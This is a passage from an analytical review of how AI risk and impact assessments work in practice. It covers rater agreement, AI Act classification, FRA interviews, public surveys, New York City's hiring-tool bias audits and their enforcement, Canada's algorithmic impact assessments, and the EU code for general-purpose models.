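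The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60 per cent) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7 per cent). Based on the published scores, chance would produce 32 per cent exact agreement, so the unweighted kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.73, because 11 of the 12 disagreements were by only one level.

With only 30 pairs of scores, the unweighted kappa could plausibly lie between about 0.15 and 0.67. The assessors agreed on 11 of 15 controls for vLLM but only 7 of 15 for KServe. In half of the 18 exact matches, both assessors gave a 0, and it is probably easier to agree that a control is missing than on how good it is.

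The assessors also didn't have to judge how bad a successful attack would be, which was the judgement the Farsight raters agreed on least. Huang and colleagues assigned the same severity to every attack because they could not tell from the files how people were using the projects.

### Does agreement depend on what assessors can inspect?

Whether assessors agree may depend on whether the evidence in front of them contains the answer or they have to imagine part of it. The psychiatrists disagreed even though they could read every response in full. They couldn't see the person who would receive each response, or what that person would do next.

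*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) complicates this. Five raters judged the probability, severity and other qualities of imagined effects of AI systems. Their agreement was fairly high, although nobody could inspect these effects either.

| Study | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of imagined harms | 3 | Weighted kappa 0.14 and 0.09 |
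| Jafari and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm from chatbot responses | 3 | ICC 0.16 and 0.19 |
| Huang and colleagues | Strength of security controls | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.73 |
| Govers and colleagues | Qualities of imagined benefits, risks and safeguards | 5 | Kendall's W 0.69 to 0.85 |

A kappa with quadratic weights is usually close to an ICC, so the first three rows are roughly comparable. Kendall's W, however, only compares rankings, so the two assessors who gave 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 points would have a perfect W of 1. People may therefore agree fairly well on which harms are worse while disagreeing about how bad they are. Such agreement could be enough for a hospital deciding what to fix first, but not for one deciding whether a risk is below a fixed limit.

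The studies also differ in their raters, scales, instructions and spread of scores, and any of these could explain part of the gap. The best evidence for the theory comes from within the security test, where the same two people used the same scale. Huang and colleagues report that disagreements clustered where a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. For vulnerability scanning in KServe, for instance, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a 2. But this explanation was proposed after the fact and rests on 12 disagreements. A proper test would have the same people rate the same hazards with and without evidence such as test results and usage logs, which none of these studies did.

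If the theory is right, the hospital should replace predictions with measurements where it can. It could run the tool on last year's patients and count how many urgent cases the tool ranks too low, instead of asking assessors how likely a dangerous delay is. Assessors would still have to judge whether those patients resemble next year's, and how bad a delay is.

### Classifying systems under the AI Act

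Deciding a system's legal class looks easier than estimating harm, because the answer should follow from the law. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues tested whether a 20-question decision tree would help. Sixteen people, seven of them with a legal background, sorted AI systems into the four risk classes of the draft AI Act. Each classified four systems without the tree and then another four with it.

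Four of the eight systems were "obvious" cases that the draft mentioned, such as a spam filter. On these, accuracy rose from 65.6 to 71.9 per cent, or from 21 to 23 correct answers out of 32. One of the extra correct answers came from the legal group and one from the others. Hanif (2023) calls the improvement slight in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the master's thesis that the experiment was part of. Some or all of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone used the tree second.

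The other four systems were harder. One was a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment, and it could be high-risk or limited-risk. Hanif and colleagues did not score accuracy on these cases because they had no reliable correct answers, but they used Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance, to measure agreement. With the tree, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on obvious cases and fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on hard ones. Among people with a legal background, agreement fell on both kinds of case.

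The samples are too small to show that the tree made people disagree. It is plausible, though, because a tree turns one vague question into several, and two people who interpret an early question differently end up on different branches. The tree saved time for people who didn't know the Act but slowed down those who did.

The final Act has different rules from the draft, and the Commission's draft guidelines now include many worked examples. These may help more than a decision tree, which only puts the questions in order, because they settle some of the hard cases.

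### Help with listing harms

Assessors can't rate a hazard they haven't thought of, so several tools are designed to help them think of more. Wang and colleagues built Farsight for people writing prompts for AI features. As they write, it shows news reports about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms.

After using Farsight, people came up with an average of 2.4 more harms on their own for a similar feature than they had before using it. For people who had used a simpler version of the tool, the increase was 3.0. People who had used a written guide that combined existing advice from Microsoft and academic researchers showed no improvement. Farsight users also thought more about misuse and about people whom a system affects indirectly. The average likelihood and severity of the harms they listed didn't change significantly, but those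 averages come from the raters who hardly agreed with each other, so a real change would have been hard to detect.

Govers and colleagues studied teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops with 54 participants, teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and proposed safeguards. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot and four discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half of the teams discussing each system had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that could suggest ideas, sort them and find real incidents.

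For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 242 ideas and teams without it produced 163. The raters also judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and their safeguards more effective (3.67 against 3.40). Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. Most teams wanted to think for themselves first and turned to the assistant when they got stuck or ran short of time. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure.

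For the kidney system, the assistant improved quality only a little. The risks were somewhat more specific to the system and the safeguards slightly more effective, but most of the other ratings did not differ significantly. Teams with the assistant produced 138 ideas against 98, which is 41 per cent more, although Govers and colleagues report an increase of 22 per cent in their text.

They suggest that AI works best when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, but they didn't recruit their teams or raters for medical knowledge, so the raters might have failed to recognize a brilliant idea about transplants. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so the result may be out of date.

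The small number of teams is a bigger limitation. The chatbot result compares three teams with three others, and the kidney result compares two with two. The researchers collected many ratings, but one unusually talkative or well-informed team could still account for much of the difference.

The assistant also made team members less anxious about the chatbot, more confident in their ability to assess its risks, and more comfortable using it or recommending it to friends and family (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97 for unassisted teams). Yet every team assessed the same chatbot, and the assisted teams had listed more risks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines trust as warranted only if a system's trustworthiness causes it, and by that standard the extra trust looks unwarranted. One participant had become more confident because the exercise showed how hard engineers try to reduce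 risks. A company could easily make the same mistake and treat a thorough list of proposed safeguards as if they were already built.

### Do better assessments change decisions?

A good template might improve decisions by making assessors consider things they would otherwise leave out. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed one with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, using the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 (*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, 2024). The template covers a system's use, risks, safeguards, benefits and governance.

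The researchers tested the template by using it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant. Another 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts compared this report with one in a more typical format. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope, but rated it lower for alignment with the AI Act than with the other two frameworks. The two reports contained mostly the same information, except that only the new one listed benefits. The test shows that participants liked the finished report, but because they did not fill in the template themselves, it does not show that the template would help them find more risks. The practitioners also worked for the company that developed the template and the meeting assistant.

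In a classroom study by Johnson and Heidari (2023), students played roles in an organisation and used one of three existing templates. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary, the template's design influenced how students perceived AI risks and who they thought was responsible for potential harm. Students in a role-play have no product to launch or manager waiting for an answer, so the result may not hold for professionals. If it does, an organisation's choice of template could affect its conclusions before anyone has looked at the system.

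An older experiment tested whether principles affect decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical problem. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. This had no observed effect on their answers compared with a control group.

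Telling people once to consider a code is a weak intervention, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from years of training or from a code enforced with penalties. The participants may also have known the right answers already. Still, the experiment gives organisations reason to doubt that publishing principles will change what their developers do.

None of these experiments followed an AI system into use, so they don't measure whether a better-rated assessment leads to less harm. A group of hospitals could test this directly, though slowly, by randomly assigning different assessment methods to its AI projects and counting dangerous delays and other harms after a year. The test would need many projects, because serious harms are often rare and hospitals differ in other ways.

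Researchers could get a quicker answer by studying systems that have already failed. They could give assessors only the information that was available before launch and count how many of the later problems the assessors predict with each method. The researchers would need to include systems that worked well, since otherwise an assessor who predicted every possible problem would get a perfect score. They would also need to choose little-known cases, so that assessors couldn't rely on remembering what went wrong.

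## What developers, deployers and the public say

Outside such experiments, organisations that build and use AI mostly still choose their own assessment method, because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people in these organisations about how they assess their systems.

FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews about AI in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six interviewees worked for providers, deployers or organisations that were both. The other 12 were experts, such as academics and civil-society staff.

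None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments mostly covered data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. Interviewees were more aware of discrimination than those in similar interviews that FRA published in 2020, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

### How organisations assess their systems

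Many assessments were informal. One organisation uses AI to search for information about asylum seekers' home countries, and one of its "unspoken premises" was that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination. A company that makes hiring software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. An interviewee there said these meetings worked as risk management, although nobody called them that. One education provider had a structured method for analysing risks but found it hard to keep up with changing criteria.

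In each area, providers and deployers failed to mention rights that their systems could plausibly affect. The table gives one example per area, and its interview counts include the experts.

| Area | Interviews | Example of a system | A right that no provider or deployer mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Software that infers an applicant's origin from their speech | Liberty |
| Education | 6 | Software that assesses young children's reading | Education |
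| Employment | 7 | A search engine that ranks job applicants | Freedom to choose an occupation |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Software that estimates whether a theft report is false | Presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Software that classifies health data for social insurance claims | Social security |

This is less damning than it looks, because people can worry about a harm without naming the right it affects. Several interviewees in education knew that their software could misjudge a child's reading, and one public-benefits provider mentioned that people might lose income. But someone who doesn't connect a wrong reading score with the right to education may well leave the part about that right blank in a fundamental rights impact assessment.

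Some deployers found specific problems and acted on them. One realised that a reading test might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they may not know certain words or references. It asked the supplier to adjust the texts and to let schools record which pupils were second-language learners.

Interviews can't show whether an organisation's checks work. Someone at an organisation that uses AI to assess prisoners' risk of violence, self-harm and reoffending told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the system's variables. An expert said that the same system seemed to systematically assign higher risk levels to Roma people. Both could be right, for example if the audits ignored ethnicity or defined bias differently. FRA promised interviewees anonymity and does not name the systems, so readers can't look up the audits.

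Some organisations don't find out what happens after they use a system's output. One deployer in the asylum system sends reports to the security authorities and never hears back, so it can't learn how many of the people it reports are harmless.

### Disagreement about a system's class

People who described the same system to FRA sometimes put it in different legal classes. Some gave reasons unrelated to the Act's definition. One said their system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said existing safeguards had ruled out any risks. Others pointed out that a human makes the final decision, but this would not take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's later draft guidelines.

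FRA suggests that interviewees may have differed in how well they knew the system and the Act. Some may also have preferred the class with fewer duties, but interviews aren't a reliable way to tell whether someone misclassified a system by mistake or because it suited them. A provider of hiring software warned that companies might avoid the Act altogether by describing their products as regression tools instead of AI, although such tools can be just as harmful.

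Companies had trouble with classification even before the Act was final. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, applied the drafts to 106 AI systems from ten business functions, such as marketing and accounting. It classified 19 systems (18 per cent) as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42 (40 per cent). The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent, while the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

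Nine of the ten human-resources systems were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. One difficult case was software that uses cameras on bridges to look for damage on trains. The cameras belong to neither the train nor the railway, but missed damage could lead to an accident, so it was hard to say whether the software was a "safety component".

The 40 per cent figure is out of date and was probably too high even at the time. Some systems were described in too little detail to classify, and discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. The final Act added the Article 6(3) exemption, and this year's Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". However, FRA's interviewees were still uncertain after lawmakers adopted the final text.

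### Safeguards that few have tested

Interviewees described many safeguards, including synthetic training data, external audits, staff training and publishing a system's code. In most cases, FRA could not establish why an organisation had chosen a safeguard, how well it worked or whether anyone had tested it. One safeguard was to let the system raise more false alarms, and to tell staff about this, so that they would not trust it blindly. This could harm more people if staff still fail to catch the false alarms.

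Many organisations relied heavily on human oversight. An interviewee in public benefits pointed out that if an official just presses a button to accept the AI's suggestion, the AI has in a sense made the decision. FRA warns that overseers can have their own biases and rely too much on a system's output, so oversight should not be the only safeguard.

The people working on hiring software seemed to have the most experience with bias. One deployer removed applicants' addresses, which can reveal social class, and used the distance to the workplace instead. In a segregated city, though, distance might also reveal class. A recruitment expert tests whether the remaining data still predict candidates' gender, and treats the data as free of gender bias if they don't. The expert also cautioned that correcting one bias can make another worse, especially for overlapping groups such as women from migrant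 backgrounds.

Even measuring bias involves choosing a metric. A deployer in employment had picked one that was easy to explain to non-technical colleagues, but said that ten other metrics could give ten different results. An organisation that reports only one metric may sincerely believe that its system is fair, though others might show that it isn't.

### Why the assessments are narrow

A lack of skills is the best-supported explanation. Several interviewees in education asked for training, and people in most areas wanted a template, checklist or questionnaire. They also wanted practical advice, and one deployer working in asylum had no use for guidance along the lines of "confirmation bias is bad". FRA also cites a Dutch pilot study in which some government bodies lacked the expertise to carry out a fundamental rights assessment.

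The Commission's draft form for these assessments meets some of this demand. It may be less welcome to the interviewee in public benefits who felt that people were "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. A school can use a form as a reminder to consider the right to education, but it still needs test results to know how often the software's assessments of children are wrong.

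Many organisations also treat the assessment as a privacy task, for which they already have forms and staff. One expert said the users of the software for spotting false police reports had done no assessment because they believed it processed no personal data. Another expert thought it did. Either way, a privacy assessment could easily miss the harm of wrongly suspecting a theft victim of fraud.

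Privacy concerns can also make bias harder to detect. CVs often leave out ethnicity, so one provider of hiring software used nationality to test for ethnic bias and admitted that nationality was not a very good substitute.

FRA notes that deployers might also not know how the systems they buy were developed, but it does not report that suppliers deliberately withhold this information. One provider working in asylum could not check whether its system's results correlated with protected characteristics, because its developers had no access to the necessary data. Another provider found it very difficult to make customers understand a system's outputs and the possible trade-offs.

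FRA does not report any interviewee saying that the people who find a risk lack the authority to stop the project, which would be a more serious problem. The closest case is a deployer in employment that measured bias by gender and age. The results raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. Interviewees did list not deploying a system until it is fit for purpose as a safeguard, so at least one of them saw delay as an option. The interviews can't show whether people who find risks have enough authority, because employees may be reluctant to say, even anonymously, that their managers ignore them.

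Commercial incentives may also matter. One provider said its customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights for the company to develop internal guidelines. Others hoped the AI Act would change this, and a deployer in the employment sector expected the Act to separate good suppliers from bad ones.

FRA does not claim that its interviews are representative. It struggled to find suitable systems and people to interview, possibly because of distrust and legal uncertainty. If the organisations that agreed to talk were the more careful ones, practice elsewhere may be worse. But the interviews took place before most official guidance existed, so practice may have improved since.

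### What companies disclose

Company disclosures cover far more organisations, but in less depth. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) examines almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. The UN Innovation Network's short summary of the findings, also titled *Responsible AI in practice*, reports that 44 per cent had an AI strategy, while one in ten had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. According to Thomson Reuters, 72 per cent conducted no AI impact assessments, and fewer than one in ten conducted ethical or human rights assessments.

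Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the 72 per cent figure is based on public disclosures and companies' own survey answers. This makes the figure less certain than it sounds. The 72 per cent could include companies that use little AI and have nothing to report, or a company that assessed its hiring software thoroughly but told nobody, perhaps on legal advice. It might leave out a company that filled in a form carelessly and mentioned it in its annual report.

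The figure for governance frameworks is easier to interpret, because it counts public commitments and companies have good reason to publicise any they make. It suggests that most companies with an AI strategy have not publicly committed to any outside framework. But neither figure shows whether an assessment ever changed a decision, or whether companies that publish more cause less harm.

### What the public considers risky

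The public's view of AI risk differs from the risk categories in the EU AI Act. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, and analysed 1,413 of the responses. They classed 12 AI systems as minimal-risk under the Act, 26 as high-risk and 10 as prohibited. Each participant was shown four of these 48 systems at random and rated how much each one threatened 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk).

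On average, people considered all 48 systems moderately risky. Data protection seemed most at risk (3.76) and the environment least (2.57). Prohibited systems scored higher than minimal-risk ones on nearly every right and value, but the largest gap was only 0.67 points, for the right to liberty. For most rights, the difference between prohibited and high-risk systems was not statistically significant. Answers were similar in all four countries.

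Participants also disagreed with the Act about how to regulate AI. Most wanted to regulate every system "in some way", including software that summarises books, which the Act largely does not regulate. For some of the systems the Act prohibits, about one in four participants favoured a ban, but most preferred other forms of regulation even for these. This fits the Commission's 2020 consultation, which Lima and colleagues cite, where 55 per cent of business respondents but only 39 per cent of citizens wanted to limit mandatory requirements to high-risk systems.

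Lima and colleagues conclude that people may support minimum standards for all AI but may not distinguish well between the risks of different systems. The survey's design may have contributed to the similar ratings. Participants read only a one-sentence description of each system, so two people could picture very different uses. The same problem may have affected the raters in the Farsight experiment. Most questions also asked about the participant's own rights, such as "your access to a fair trial". A German citizen has little reason to think that software for screening asylum seekers threatens their own access to a fair trial, even if they consider it dangerous for the people it screens.

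Lima and colleagues also set a strict benchmark, expecting prohibited systems to score around 6 if people agreed with the Act. This was strict because a system can deserve a ban for the damage it does to one right without being an extreme threat to 12 others. For example, the Act prohibits software that infers pupils' emotions in class, though such software poses little threat to the environment.

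People seem to distinguish between uses when asked about specific ones. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of about 26,400 people, which FRA cites, 57 per cent had a negative view of using digital technologies, including AI, to select job applicants. Only 22 per cent thought that such technologies had a negative impact on social security benefits. The second question also covered harmless uses, such as looking up one's rights online, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

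FRA also talked to 18 members of the public, six each about education, hiring and policing. Participants in all three groups wanted humans to stay involved, and several worried about bias. But in the larger survey, human oversight came last among ten of the Act's requirements (4.05 on a scale from 0 to 6), while accuracy, robustness and safety came first (4.58). The gap is small, but it gives organisations little reason to assume that a human reviewer will reassure people about a system that makes many mistakes.

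## What published assessments contain

New York City and Canada's federal government require some organisations to publish their assessments. Outsiders can therefore see what an assessor measured and left out, whereas interviews and surveys depend on what organisations are willing to tell researchers. Developers of general-purpose models also publish reports, although their models have no single use to assess.

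### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool advances applicants from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it is 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination, so this tool only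 just passes. If it had advanced one more man, the women's ratio would have been 0.78. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the company interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the published audit would not show.

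Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark for the audit, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers do not have to take any specific action based on the results. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

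### What the posted audits report

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit.

| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Data from real hiring | 75 per cent of reports |
| Test data | 16 per cent of reports |
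| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53 per cent of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54 per cent of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83 per cent of audits |
| No identifiable job or position | 62 per cent of audits |
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86 per cent of audits |

Most audits omit the date of first use, which the law requires employers to publish. Some audits report ratios above 1, which should be impossible because the law compares every group with the one that did best. Most of these ratios arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

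The 53 per cent figure makes the results look worse than they are, because one audit can report many ratios and is counted if any of them is low. Of the individual breakdowns, such as all the results by race for one tool, 23 per cent included a ratio below 0.8. None of these was a breakdown by sex alone. In 41 per cent of them, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed fewer clear trends. Chance can also produce low ratios, particularly when an auditor compares many small groups with whichever one happened to do best.

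Missing data could raise or lower the impact ratios. Suppose that in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. The city does not let auditors infer people's race or sex, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves the data incomplete.

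Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This often excluded Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives. The rule makes sense for a few hundred applicants, because a ratio based on three or four people would mean very little. In a pool of 100,000, however, the auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is easily large enough to analyse.

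An auditor may use test data when there are too few real applicants, but the city has set no requirements for their quality. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to create fake scores for applicants. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit would probably find little bias even if the real tool was biased. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

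Real data can be uninformative too, because employers can legally pool it. A company using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of only other companies' applicants, even if those companies hire for different jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in them, probably because the reports drew on the same analyses. Pooling may explain this, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much the audit reflects JetBlue's hiring.

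Some companies drew much stronger conclusions than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the published audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

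### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits in autumn 2023 the way a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the law had been in force for only a few months. But the later, far more thorough search by Gerchick and colleagues still found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies.

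These counts can't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders don't know which employers the law covers. It covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same CV software. One gives its score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview and references 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an employer without an audit could be breaking the law, be legally exempt or not use such a tool. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

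Employers may also hold back audits with bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

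Selective publication could make the failure rate look much lower than it is. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 90 per cent of those with good results publish them but only 10 per cent of those with bad results do, the public will see 54 good audits and 4 bad ones, which is a failure rate of 7 per cent instead of 40.

The real effect is probably smaller than this, since some employers clearly do publish unflattering figures. More than half of the audits in the larger collection include at least one low ratio. Still, nobody can use the posted audits to estimate how biased hiring tools in New York are, or whether they have become less biased since 2023.

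### How the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in a December 2025 report that enforcement was ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

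In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI therefore has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, though its account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

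Two public bodies reviewed the same 32 companies and reached very different conclusions. The figures do not mean that 17 of the companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company may have had several. Lack of effort may explain more of the difference than honest disagreement. The city had a workbook for such reviews and had arranged for technical help from its technology office, but the Comptroller found that it used neither to judge these companies.

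The 32 companies were also the easiest to check, because researchers had already found their audits. To catch companies that posted nothing, the city relied mostly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

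The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it focused on complaints because its resources were limited. But so few complaints got through that it would have had little evidence for or against widespread violations. The city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints better, consult its technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found.

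Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner and is creating a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The largest case WilmerHale describes is a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. The department will have to divide its attention between hiring audits and such cases, but the city should at least have the staff to detect when an auditor has fabricated data.

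### Canada's published assessments

Canada's federal departments publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaires on government websites, so researchers don't have to search each department's site the way the Cornell students searched employers' sites. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to review each assessment on a schedule and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

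Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The immigration department alone had published seven by December 2023, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a written question. Comparing the 22 assessments with the 409 systems in the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025, is a poor way to measure how many departments follow the rules. The register also includes early projects and internal tools, many of which make no decisions about the public and may not need an assessment.

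A published assessment can be complete and still explain very little. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to explain the answers. It contained little about why the tool might cause harm and no details of the tool's training or design, so a reader who disagreed with a "no" would have had nothing to check it against.

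The most detailed study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), concerns software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas from abroad by risk level, which affects how the department processes them. The study compares the published assessment of the software and a peer review by the National Research Council with applicants' experiences, as discussed on Reddit.

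They found three gaps. The official documents emphasise transparency, but applicants couldn't see how the department had reached a decision and tried to work it out by comparing their cases online. The documents describe one uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on their position in the international system of visas and borders. The assessment also didn't adequately capture the harm of waiting.

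Delays are easy to overlook in a questionnaire about decisions. Suppose a woman applies for a visa to attend her sister's wedding and gets it a month after the ceremony. If the department counts only wrong refusals, it will count her case as a success. If she applied from a country whose applicants the software often sorts into a slower queue, many others may also get their visas too late.

Reddit users are not a representative sample, and people whose applications went smoothly have less reason to post. Applicants also can't tell whether the software, a staff shortage or a missing document caused a delay. So although the study identifies a harm that the department should have assessed more carefully, it can't show how much of that harm the software causes. The department could find out by comparing waiting times across risk levels and nationalities, before and after it introduced the system.

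Canada's AI register has similar gaps. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems serve internal purposes. The entries include details such as a system's capabilities, data sources, users and vendor, but mostly leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results. The researchers warn that such a register may offer "visibility without contestability", since a person can learn that a system exists without learning enough to challenge it.

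The study did not measure how closely its researchers agreed in interpreting the entries, so other researchers might judge some entries more kindly. It may also be unfair to expect a full assessment from what is basically a list. Linking each entry to the system's impact assessment, where there is one, would help. But the entries omit the details that determine whether human oversight works, and an impact assessment may not supply them either if it is a yes/no questionnaire.

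None of these studies measures how many of Canada's assessments are specific enough to test, or how many led a department to change or abandon a system. Researchers could begin with the updates the directive requires. New safeguards or a narrower use in a department's later assessment would be some evidence that the process had an effect.

### Models without a fixed use

New York's audits and Canada's assessments concern systems with a known purpose. A general-purpose model can screen CVs, summarise novels or read a nurse's notes, so assessors cannot identify the harms of one known use and derive a threshold from them.

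Suppose a model overlooks an important detail in 1 per cent of the documents it reads. A publisher that uses it to summarise manuscripts can probably accept that. If a hospital uses it to read the notes on 1,000 urgent patients a year, the model could miss symptoms in 10 of them, and how many come to harm depends on whether a nurse notices. The developer may know the 1 per cent figure, but it doesn't know how many patients there are, how ill they are or how busy the nurses will be, so it can't calculate the residual risk and compare it with a limit. The 1 per cent figure may also be wrong for this hospital, because hurried triage notes are very different from the documents in a typical test.

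Developers can more easily assess dangers that depend less on any one customer, for example whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, follows this approach. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models and focuses on four risks:

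- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers that sign this chapter define risk levels in advance, largely by what a model can do, and decide which levels they will accept. They then test the model, allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

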